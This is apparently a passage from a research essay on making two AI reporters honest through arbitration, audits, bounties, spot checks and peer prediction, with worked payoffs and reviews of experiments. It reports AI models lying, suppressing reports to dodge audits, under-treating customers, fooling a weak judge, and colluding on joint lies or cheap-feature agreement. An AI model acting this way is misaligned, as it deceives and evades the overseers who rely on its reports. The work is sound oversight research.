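|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds on new programs | It has the skill | How well it would do against better-defended software |
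| It succeeds only with detailed hints | Not shown | How much of the skill came from the hints |
| A copy succeeds after a little training | It probably has most of the skill | How much the copy learned from the training |
| The model and the trained copy both fail | Not shown | Whether they lack the skill or are hiding it |

If the arbiter finds that a skill was "not shown", it shouldn't rule for the developer and impose the full penalty on the second system. Suppose the second system knows that the model has the skill but has only a 60% chance of demonstrating it. With the software example's bounty of 20 and penalty of 40, reporting the skill would earn 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4 on average, so the system would do better to stay silent. With a penalty of 20, it would earn 4 on average. A system that invented the accusation would almost always lose 20, so the smaller penalty still deters false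 accusations unless they bring some other benefit, such as delaying a rival's product.

The developer also has to expect to lose by lying. If denying the skill gains 10 when the lie isn't exposed, and a demonstration exposes it 60% of the time, any penalty above 6.7 deters the lie. If the second system can produce a demonstration only 10% of the time, the penalty has to be above 90. Even a perfect arbiter can't make up for a second system that is bad at bringing out the model's skills. And because the developer may not know what its model can do, a penalty that large could fall on an honest mistake.

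After a ruling of "not shown", the regulator has to decide whether to lift restrictions. Lifting them rewards models and developers for hiding skills, but keeping them restricts even models that lack the skill. The regulator could avoid rewarding low scores by applying the same safeguards to every model with similar training, regardless of score. This resembles the common limit in Bergemann and colleagues' example.

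## Do language models respond to the threat of review?

The penalties in the previous sections are useful only if they change what an AI system reports. A developer could state in a model's instructions that a false report risks a penalty, and the model might then decide that lying isn't worth it. Or the developer could apply the penalty in training, which could make false reports rarer even if the model never reasons about the penalty. Researchers have tried both, mostly with rules simpler than costly arbitration.

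### What models report when nobody checks

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested eight models in a game without review. The model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a listener, who then tries to guess the number. The model's instructions give it the highest payoff if the listener's guess is above the true number by a fixed amount, called the bias. A false message carries no penalty.

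In Crawford and Sobel's standard theory of such games, a listener who knows about the bias can't take a precise message at face value, so only vague messages are credible. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has just two messages, which amount to "below 0.26" and "above 0.26".

The models' messages were far more informative than those in the equilibrium. On a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals the number completely), they scored 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the equilibrium. The models typically added their bias to the true number, so 0.50 became 0.62. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own payoff.

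A listener who knows a system's bias can correct for this exaggeration, but a principal that doesn't know the bias can't tell an inflated 0.62 from a true one. Two systems with the same bias would also give the same false number.

The models were no worse off for being informative, because the listener in this experiment was a statistical procedure that learned from the messages how to undo the exaggeration. Against such a listener, a model with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 by revealing the number and 0.050 by following the two-message equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what models would do if being vague served them better. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the newer reasoning models often named a correct interval and the older models almost never did, so some models can follow the equilibrium strategy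 when prompted.

Models do lie in games where lying helps them win. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), 38 models played a game that rewarded winning and had weak oversight, and all 38 lied about their faction.

### Audits that reward silence

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a review. They asked models to explain their own answers by scoring each part of a question, called a factor, from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. A verifier can check a score by changing that factor and asking the model again.

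Suppose a model is asked which of two job candidates a manager will probably hire, and one of them arrived five minutes late. If the model's answer changes when the verifier removes the job's punctuality requirement, that requirement should score 1. If the answer stays the same when the verifier changes the candidates' race and gender, race and gender should score 0.

These checks take many extra queries, so the verifier can audit only some of the factors. One obvious rule is proportional auditing, where a factor's chance of being audited rises with the importance the model reports for it. Under a report-independent rule, the verifier fixes the chances in advance.

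Proportional auditing gives the model a reason to report that no factor affected its answer. In an audit, the model loses the squared difference between its score and the verifier's estimate, which is imprecise because it comes from only three tests. If a factor changes the answer half the time, an honest score of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average, because three tests can never come out at exactly one half. A false score of 0 would lose 0.333 on average, but under the proportional rule the verifier never audits a factor with a score of 0, so a model that gives every factor a 0 loses nothing.

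Audit rates can safely depend on the report if the audits target the claims that liars want to make. In Border and Sobel's tax scheme, the principal audits people who say they are poor. Proportional auditing instead exempts a model that claims that nothing influenced it.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a floor, a share of the audit budget reserved for checks that don't depend on the report. Suppose the verifier can make one audit per question and every factor changes the answer half the time. An honest model still loses 0.083 on average. A model that reports only zeros now loses 0.333 in each reserved audit, so honesty is better once more than 25% of the budget is reserved. If every factor changes the answer 90% of the time, the tests are less noisy and reserving 3.6% is enough. In the researchers' data, a 10% floor made honesty better than reporting all zeros for almost every question.

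Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a perfectly rational agent would report, using about 4,000 sets of test results from real models:

| Audit rule | Factors reported truthfully | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 63.1% | 36.9% of factors scored as 0 |
| Proportional, with a bonus for each audited factor that the agent had reported | 36.5% | 63.1% of factors overstated |
| Proportional, with a 10% floor | about 98% | Few |
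| Report-independent | 100% | None |

The bonus was meant to discourage silence, but it rewarded claims that irrelevant factors mattered. Two other scoring formulas gave much the same results, so the problem comes from the choice of what to audit.

### Stated payoffs and inferred payoffs

The same researchers then tested five real models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. They gave each model a question, a description of the audit rule and a menu of possible reports, and told it to maximise its expected reward. The menu included the truthful report, one with only zeros and one that listed every factor as important.

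In one version, the menu showed the expected reward for each report, and the models overwhelmingly chose to report zeros under proportional auditing and the truth under report-independent auditing. In the other version, the models had to work out the best choice from the description of the rule, and they chose the truthful report much less often.

The version with stated rewards is weak evidence that models respond to audits, because its prompt told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown, which they could do by finding the largest number in a list. The version without stated rewards is closer to costly arbitration, where a reporter knows the rules but has to work out what a lie is worth.

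Feedback seems to help models respond as the theory predicts. In a third experiment, the models played several rounds and saw their scores after each one. Proportional auditing led to more suppression and less accurate reports than the other rule. In 20-round games with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this difference appeared early and persisted. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction, because the models did not consistently find the best strategy.

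A developer could therefore make the threat clearer by stating the expected payoffs of a true and a false report. This is safe only if the true report has the higher expected payoff. Under a badly designed rule, as in the proportional case, the model would learn from the same statement how to gain from a false report.

### When disagreement triggers the review

Under costly arbitration, too, whether a system is reviewed depends on what it reports, since it can avoid review by giving the answer it expects from its peer. If the peer has probably missed something, the system's safest option is to leave it out.

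With the numbers from the software example, a system that reports a flaw its peer has almost certainly missed earns 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 14 on average if the dispute reaches the arbiter. Without the bounty it would lose 4, so it would do better to stay silent. Any bounty above about 4.4 makes reporting the better choice.

Spot checks on reports that agree could serve the same purpose as Zhang and colleagues' floor, but reserving 10% of the reviews for them would not be enough. With an arbitration rate of 14% and no bounty, the system loses 0.14 × 4 = 0.56 on average if it reports the flaw. It loses 36 if it stays silent and a spot check follows, so the principal would have to check more than 1.6% of agreed reports to make silence worse. If honest mistakes are as rare as in the earlier example, only about one case in 180 goes to the arbiter because of a disagreement, and these spot checks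 would almost quadruple the number of reviews. A bounty takes far fewer resources, particularly if it is only a higher score in training.

A report that lists several flaws has the same problem on a smaller scale. Each extra item could lead to a disagreement, so a system has a reason to leave out items it is unsure about unless the rules reward correct additions. The principal could have each item arbitrated separately and reward the system for each one the arbiter upholds.

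### Experts who know more than their customers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to simulate markets like those for car repairs, where an expert seller knows what the customer needs but the customer doesn't. Four AI experts competed for four AI customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap treatment cost 2 and solved only the small one. A customer gained 10 if the treatment worked, or could stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

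When there were no rules, experts with no stated goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, which averaged about 8. Customers would have lost 3 on average by entering the market, and none did.

A verifiability rule let customers see which treatment they had received, so experts had to charge the price for that treatment. This prevented overcharging but not under-treatment. At average prices of about 4 and 7, an expert earned 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, and so had a reason to always use the cheap one. All the customers still entered the market, although they could expect to make only 1 with such experts. Erlei and Meub found that the customers looked at how low the prices were and largely ignored the incentives those prices gave the expert.

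Under a liability rule, the expert had to solve the customer's problem. All the customers entered, and even at a price of 8 they kept 2 each. Unlike a penalty, this rule removed the option of giving the cheap treatment to a customer with a big problem, so the experts never had to weigh the gain from cheating in this way against a fine. Where experts could still cheat by overcharging, those without a stated concern for others did so.

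Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds. Verifiability and reputation had inconsistent effects on the total income of the eight participants:

| Experts' stated goal | Could customers recognise an expert from earlier rounds? | Total income with no rules | Total income with verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 234 | 129 |
| None | Yes | 322 | 242 |
| Maximise own payoff | No | about 244 | 158 |
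| Maximise own payoff | Yes | about 155 | 201 |

With self-interested experts and no verifiability, being able to recognise experts reduced customers' combined income from 160 to 55, about half of what they would have received by staying out. Recognition should have helped customers avoid dishonest experts, but low prices kept them returning to experts who under-treated them.

The experts' goals mattered much more than these rules. Telling them to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff of both sides, almost eliminated under-treatment, although the experts told to care about fairness often gave the expensive treatment to customers who didn't need it. A principal can give its own system such an instruction, but usually can't control the instructions of a system that another firm supplies.

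GPT-5.1 cheated in this market without being told to be selfish, whereas the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game revealed nearly everything. Cheating was profitable and required no false statement, only a choice of treatment and price. The instructions also used neutral terms such as "Player A", and Brown and colleagues found that people lied far more when their false reports had neutral labels.

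### Bidding truthfully in an auction

Some rules make honesty the best choice whatever anyone else does, such as those of a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran such auctions with three AI bidders. The item was worth a different amount to each bidder, and the highest value was 90.

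In all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, the winning bid was exactly 90. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every time with both models, so someone who looked only at who won would not have noticed the difference.

These inaccurate bids also barely reduced the models' payoffs. If the second-highest bid was 65, any higher bid would have won at the same price. Both models are small and well behind the frontier, so the test can't establish how current models bid. But it gives some reason to be cautious about rules that reward truth only slightly more than a lie, such as the 0.25-point advantage in the software example with 15% arbitration.

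### Training a model to confess

A training penalty doesn't require the model to calculate anything. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early experiment in training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report honestly.

After the model answers a user, it is asked for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score does not affect the reward for the original answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those numbers although the counts were wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

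OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had broken its instructions in half the cases, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

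A confession brings no punishment for the original misbehaviour. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar of OpenAI compare it to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it got by cheating. In the software example, there would then be nothing to gain from a false report, so any arbitration rate above zero would deter a lone liar.

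The separation also seemed to protect confessions from a poor judge. OpenAI deliberately used a weaker model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool this judge with its answers, which became less accurate. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because a truthful account is easier to produce than a false one that convinces a judge. If that holds more widely, it would help with disputes where the arbiter is less capable than the reporters. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computing power.

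Keeping the gain from lying at zero is harder outside training. A developer can ignore a confession when scoring the original answer, but a regulator who learns that a model has a dangerous skill will want to restrict it. Developers may also be tempted to use confessions to train away the behaviour they reveal. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that this would favour both honest models that don't misbehave and dishonest models that do. A principal that arbitrates between two reporters faces the same choice, because if it later uses a true report against the reporter, the reporter has a reason to lie next time.

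### Training on how answers compare

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Qiu and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse the damage by training it with peer prediction, where the reward comes from comparing reports, without an arbiter or an answer key.

To produce the training data, the researchers had four copies of the ordinary Llama model answer questions from a collection of about 37,000, on subjects from mathematics to law. They told one copy to deceive. They scored each answer by how much it helped a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters instead of 8 billion, predict the other copies' answers. They then formed 120,000 pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trained the deceptive model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

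This restored most of the accuracy lost to deceptive training. It also worked better than having a model judge the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, such judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction could identify deceptive answers from models more than 100 times larger than the scoring model. Peer prediction took 20–80 GPU hours to evaluate two models on the full set of questions, compared with 10–30 hours for a judge to evaluate one.

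The result is encouraging for schemes that compare reports, because it shows that comparison can produce a useful training signal even when no one knows the right answers. But three of the four copies had no instruction to deceive, so an answer that was consistent with the others was usually honest. The theorems behind the method cover a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to further research. The model had also learned to deceive from examples and gained nothing by deceiving, whereas costly arbitration has to work on reporters who gain by lying.

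### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments put two language models through costly arbitration. No such experiment seems to have been published, although it would be easy to miss one in a literature growing this fast.

This experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could use questions with known answers, treat the answer key as the arbiter, and reverse a tenth of its rulings to imitate an arbiter who is right 90% of the time. The model under test would gain 10 whenever the principal acted on a particular false answer. The other reporter could initially be a program that always tells the truth.

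With the penalty and bounty from the software example, a lie would earn 3.1 on average at an arbitration rate of 5% and lose 4.5 at a rate of 25%. A model that lied only at the lower rate would be responding to the threat of review. If it told the truth at both rates, it would be honest for some other reason, as many buyers in the Melbourne experiment were. Researchers could run the test once with the payoffs stated, once with only the rules stated, and once after training the model under each arbitration rate.

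## What if both reports contain the same lie or the same mistake?

When two AI systems both report that flawed code is sound, there is no disagreement to arbitrate, whether they lied or made the same mistake. Better rewards can prevent some joint lies, but they can't make a system detect a flaw it missed.

### The price of breaking a joint lie

In the software example, with a penalty of 40 and a coin-toss default, two systems that deny the same flaw earn 10 each.

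With a bounty of 20, a system that switches to the truth earns 5 + 10*q*, where *q* is the share of disagreements the principal arbitrates. Switching therefore earns more than not switching only if the principal arbitrates over half of all disagreements.

A larger bounty helps a great deal. For any bounty *W*, the system that switches earns

5(1 − *q*) + *q*(0.9*W* − 3).

With a bounty of 40, this becomes 5 + 28*q*, which is more than 10 once *q* exceeds about 18%. The required rates for several bounties are:

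| Bounty | Arbitration rate that deters a lone lie | Arbitration rate that breaks a joint lie |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.8% | No rate is enough |
| 20 | 13.2% | 50% |
| 30 | 13.5% | 26% |
| 40 | 13.9% | 18% |
| 50 | 14.3% | 13.5% |

A bounty of 48 allows the lowest rate that satisfies both conditions, about 14%.

However, if the bounty is larger than the penalty, two systems that share their earnings could profit by inventing disputes about sound code. With a bounty of 50 and a penalty of 40, they would gain a net 10 from every dispute that reaches the arbiter. The principal can avoid this by keeping the bounty at 40 or less, which means arbitrating at least 18% of disagreements.

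The bounty also has to increase with the gain from lying. Even if the principal arbitrates every disagreement, the bounty must exceed the gain from the lie plus a ninth of the penalty. If each system gained 100 from the lie and the bounty stayed at 40, telling the truth would earn at most 50.

### Repeated play, side deals and shared goals

With a bounty of 40 and an arbitration rate of 25%, one system's average payoffs are:

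| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | 12 |
| Lies | −4 | 10 |

In both columns, a system earns more by telling the truth, yet both systems would be better off if both lied than if both told the truth. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round, two self-interested systems should tell the truth. Lying might still persist in at least three ways.

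If the two systems may meet again, each could lie as long as the other does and tell the truth forever after a betrayal. A system that betrays the other by telling the truth then earns 2 extra now but loses 10 in every later round, so lying together is worthwhile if the chance of another round is above one in six. Arbitrating every disagreement would raise the payoff from a betrayal to 33, but four rounds of joint lying earn 40.

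The two systems may also make a side deal. If one betrays the other, the betrayer gains 2 and the other loses 14, so the second system can offer the first more than 2 to stay loyal and still be better off. It could offer money or a favour in a later task.

Systems that share a goal can tell the same lie without making a deal. If one firm runs both systems, it both pays the penalty and collects the bounty. The joint lie earns the firm 20, while a dispute earns it 12 − 4 = 8. More arbitration only lowers what the firm earns from a dispute. The same could be true of two copies of one model if their developer trained them on their combined score.

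The principal can make repeated play harder by changing the pairs often, hiding each reporter's identity and preventing the reporters from exchanging messages. These measures don't help if both systems already want the same outcome and care little about the bounty.

### Different models, same mistakes

Honest systems can also agree on a wrong answer. The software example assumed that two systems, each wrong about one codebase in twenty, make their mistakes independently, so both would be wrong about only 0.25% of codebases. Measurements of real models suggest that this figure is much too low.

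*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, where every question had three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, which usually offered more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

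Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the important figure is how often both models are wrong at once. Accurate models will usually both be right even if their errors are independent, and a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5.

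In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probability that a model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

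Those models are now old, but recent ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. By the researchers' measure, the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

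If this correlation applied to code reviews, two systems that were each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong in 2.9% of cases, nearly 12 times as often as if their errors were independent. They would disagree in 4.2% of cases instead of 9.5%. Even if a perfect arbiter settled every disagreement, 2.9% of decisions would still be wrong, compared with 5% if the principal had asked only one system. The principal might also take the small number of disputes as a sign that the systems were doing well.

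People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Asking the models how sure they are may not expose the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test in which GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model both got 15 difficult science questions wrong and chose the same wrong answer to 10 of them. The models tended to give shared wrong answers with high confidence.

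More reporters help only if the principal uses their disagreements well. On a test of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A principal that sent every disagreement to an accurate arbiter could catch nearly all of the vote's errors, but the arbiter would probably have to hear many cases.

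### When people ruled only on the disagreements

In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) built a test set using a procedure much like costly arbitration, but without the penalties. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately labelled 800 claims that reviewers had made about scientific papers, such as a complaint that a paper lacked a certain experiment. Each model chose one of four labels for each claim, ranging from "supported" to "not determined". A person then ruled on the claims where the labels differed.

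The researchers did this twice, first with the paper's authors' replies as evidence and then with the paper itself:

| Evidence | Claims on which the models agreed | Disputes where GPT-5-mini was right | Disputes where Claude was right | Disputes where neither was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' replies | 60.0% | 49.4% | 42.5% | 8.1% |
| The paper | 57.4% | 49.3% | 40.2% | 10.3% |

The last column matters for any question with more than two possible answers. An arbiter who had to uphold one of the two reports would have endorsed a wrong label in roughly one dispute in ten. The rules should let the arbiter reject both reports and penalise both reporters.

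The person who settled the disputes never saw the claims on which the models agreed. Separately, two people labelled 300 of the claims by hand, and the automated labels matched theirs on 271 (90.3%). This is reassuring about the labels as a whole, but the sample mixed claims on which the models agreed with claims that a person had already settled. If the models had agreed on 60% of the sample, the 29 errors could mean that anywhere from none to about 16% of the agreed labels were wrong.

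*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that AI systems can agree with each other and still differ from experts. Experts compared pairs of literature reviews, some written by people and some by AI systems, and AI judges made 500 of the same comparisons. When judging which review was more useful overall, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which come from different developers, agreed 75% of the time. Qwen3 matched the experts only 61% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 86% of the time.

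Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the experts could declare a tie, and the judge then received half credit whatever it chose. But the rankings also differed. The experts ranked the human-written reviews first, while Qwen3 ranked them near the bottom and put GPT-5.2's reviews at the top. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI judges share a bias toward fluent, well-formatted text and give too little weight to whether the claims have real support.

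The AI judges agreed with each other 74% of the time on the quality of the reviews' suggestions for research, compared with 56% for the experts. A principal who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have wrongly trusted the AI judges over the experts.

### Paying reporters to match each other

Peer prediction rewards agreement. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes the classic version, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. Like peer discipline, it scores each report by how well it predicts the other.

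Suppose that each of two systems finds a flaw in 20% of codebases. When one finds a flaw, there is a 60% chance that the other has found one too. When one finds nothing, that chance is 10%. The principal therefore reads "flaw" as a 60% prediction that the other system will say "flaw", and "no flaw" as a 10% prediction. With a standard scoring formula, multiplied by 100, the payments are:

| A system's report | Payment if the other says "flaw" | Payment if the other says "no flaw" |
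|---|---|---|
| "Flaw" | 68 | 28 |
| "No flaw" | −62 | 98 |

If the other system is honest, a system that finds a flaw earns an average of 52 by reporting it and 2 by hiding it. A system that finds nothing earns 82 by saying so and 32 by inventing a flaw. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the principal needs no arbiter.

Two honest systems earn 76 each on average. But two systems that always say "no flaw" earn 98 each without reading the code, and neither can earn more by changing its strategy alone. So the payments that make honesty stable also make it stable for both systems to give the same uninformative report.

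When there are two possible reports, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett make the honest equilibrium pay more than every other by choosing the scoring formula carefully and modifying the payments slightly. Their method requires that the principal know how the reporters' observations are related and that one of the two observations be more common than the other. The reporters could still agree to lie if they gain from something outside the payments, such as the release of flawed code.

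The evidence from people is mixed. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett describe an online experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than under peer-prediction payments. But the task took little effort, and the experimenters told participants only what they would be paid, not that honesty was an equilibrium.

### Agreeing on something cheap

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that lazy reporters can agree with one another without giving the same answer every time. Students who grade one another's essays can quickly see an essay's length or its number of spelling mistakes. If they all grade by length, their grades will match perfectly and will vary from essay to essay, as careful grades would. Two AI systems could likewise base their reports on the size of a codebase.

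A scheme that uses only the reports can't detect which feature of the work they reflect. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that for any peer-prediction scheme that doesn't rely on prior knowledge of how the reporters' observations are related, there are settings where every reporter earns more by using an irrelevant feature that takes little effort to observe than by doing the work.

Spot checks against a trusted review can be combined with a flat fee for unchecked reports or with payment for agreeing with a peer. Suppose careful work costs the reporter 5, and a checked report earns 45 on average if it is careful and 20 if it is careless. Under the flat fee, careful work earns the extra 25 only when the report is checked, so the principal has to check at least 20% of reports to cover the cost of 5.

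Now suppose that unchecked reports earn 30 when the reporters match on a cheap feature, but only 20 on average when they work carefully, because careful reviewers sometimes differ. For everyone to prefer careful work, the checks have to make up for this difference as well:

25*p* − 5 > 10(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of reports that the principal checks. The solution is a share above 43%, more than twice as high. The peer payments have made the checks less effective by adding a reward for shared carelessness. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the flat fee never needs more checks than the alternative for all the general-purpose schemes they knew of, under mild conditions. It also makes careful work the best choice whatever the other reporters do.

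Their comparison assumes that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the reports. They suggest that dropping this assumption might catch empty agreements more efficiently. Costly arbitration drops it, but sends the checks to disagreements, so an empty agreement never triggers a check.

### What later designs can and can't fix

A scheme called correlated agreement removes the reward for giving the same answer every time. The score is how often two reporters agree about the same codebase, minus how often one reporter's answer about one codebase matches the other's answer about a different codebase. Two systems that always report "no flaw" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero.

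Reviewers who rely on an easily observed feature, such as a codebase's size, can still score higher than careful ones. Suppose two careful reviewers agree 80% of the time about the same codebase and 50% of the time across different ones. Their score is the difference, 0.3. Two careless reviewers who both say "flaw" about the larger half of the codebases agree 100% and 50% of the time, so they score 0.5.

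*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes another method, enforced agreement, for yes-or-no questions. The principal sets a quota for each answer in advance. If the quota is 20 "flaw" reports in 100 and a system submits none, the principal changes 20 of its answers, chosen at random, to "flaw" before comparing them with the other system's. This removes the incentive to overuse the common answer.

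Their method also solves a problem with rewards that aren't proportional to scores. A worker who receives a bonus only above a certain score may prefer a risky lie to the safer truth, even if the truth scores higher on average. Under enforced agreement, honesty gives at least as good a chance as lying of reaching any given score. This would be useful for AI systems, since a developer can't be sure how a model weighs a high score against a moderate one. But the guarantee holds only if the other reporter is honest, so it doesn't cover joint lies.

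A design by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also describe, does rule out equilibria other than honest reporting. The principal arranges reporters in layers, checks the top layer against trusted reviews, and scores each lower layer against the one above. With two AI systems, the principal would spot-check the first and reward the second for matching it. The first then has reason to be honest whatever the second does, so the second has reason to be honest too. The principal still has to fund enough spot checks to keep the first system honest, and the scheme could fail if the two systems made a side deal.

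### Spot checks on agreements

The most direct remedy for a false agreement is to have the arbiter check some of the reports that agree. With the original payoffs, a joint lie earns each system 10 − 45*s*, where *s* is the share of agreements checked. The right share depends on whether the systems act separately or as a team.

If the two AI systems act separately, the principal only has to make telling the truth earn more than lying for one of them. With a bounty of 20 and a 15% arbitration rate, telling the truth while the other lies earns 6.5, so checking 8% of agreements is enough. If the systems collude, the joint lie has to earn less than honesty, which requires checking more than 24% of agreements. A single reporter would require the same rate, so the second report no longer reduces the checking needed.

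If a coin toss settles the disputes that don't reach the arbiter, colluding systems can also have one lie while the other tells the truth, and the lie will still be accepted in half of those disputes. Deterring this with a bounty of 20 also means arbitrating about 43% of disagreements. If the bounty equals the penalty, no arbitration rate is high enough to deter it, because the pair as a whole loses nothing when the arbiter rules. Holding back the release by default, instead of tossing a coin, removes this option.

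The next table compares the costs under the coin toss if the systems are in fact honest and each makes independent mistakes 2% of the time:

| Bounty | Disagreements arbitrated | Agreements checked | Does it stop a colluding pair? | Reviews per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 0% | No | 8 |
| 20 | 15% | 8% | No | 83 |
| 20 | 45% | 25% | Yes | 258 |

In all three versions, a single joint lie is unstable if the systems act separately. For such systems, a larger bounty is a much better use of money than spot checks. Protecting against collusion takes more than 30 times as many reviews.

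Spot checks are an expensive way to find honest mistakes. With error rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.56, about 3% of agreements would be wrong. At $74,000 per audit, the company would spend around $2.4 million for each shared mistake it found, whereas every audit of a disagreement reveals a wrong report. A small sample is still useful for estimating how common shared mistakes are. If 300 random agreements contained no mistakes, the company could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its agreements were wrong.

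The arbiter for these checks shouldn't be an AI model similar to the ones being checked. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

### Reporters from different developers

Using a second system from another developer is worthwhile because it makes side deals and shared goals less likely, but it may do little to prevent both systems from making the same honest mistake. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, and 0.40 among three models from Google.

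They found much less correlation, about 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones, meaning models that anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the amount of independent information. For a principal with only two reporters, though, the small model's own errors cancel most of the benefit. Suppose a leading model is wrong 8% of the time and a small one 34% of the time, as in this experiment. The average correlations imply roughly these results:

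| Pair | Both wrong | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| One leading model and one small model | 3.6% | 35% |

Shared mistakes would drop modestly, but the arbiter would receive more than five times as many disputes. A second system has to be accurate and different from the first, and such systems seem to be rare. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which mistakes models share. A principal could do this before choosing a pair, instead of assuming that different brands will make different mistakes.

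### Separate information

The principal can also give the two systems different evidence. One could read the source code while the other tests the running program. A misleading comment in the code would then affect only one of them, and fewer easily observed features would be available to both.

*Peerify* shows how many extra disputes separate evidence might cause. The final labels from the authors' replies matched those from the papers on only 21.9% of claims, even though the same two models worked on both. Much of the difference arose because the two sources answered slightly different questions. For example, an author may concede a point that the paper doesn't settle. If every mismatch went to an arbiter, almost four in five claims would need review. Giving the systems separate evidence is practical only when each has enough to answer the whole question.

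### Planted cases with known answers

Planted errors can keep checkers from approving everything unread. They also help against a joint lie and may be much cheaper than spot checks. If both systems say that code with a planted error is sound, the principal knows at once that both are wrong, without paying an arbiter.

Whether a system gains by lying about a flaw depends on how likely it is that the principal planted the flaw. If the lie gains 10 on real code and loses 40 on planted code, lying loses on average once more than 20% of flawed cases are planted. Planted cases can still be a tiny share of all the code. If one real codebase in 20 has a serious flaw, one planted case for every 60 real ones makes up a quarter of the flawed cases.

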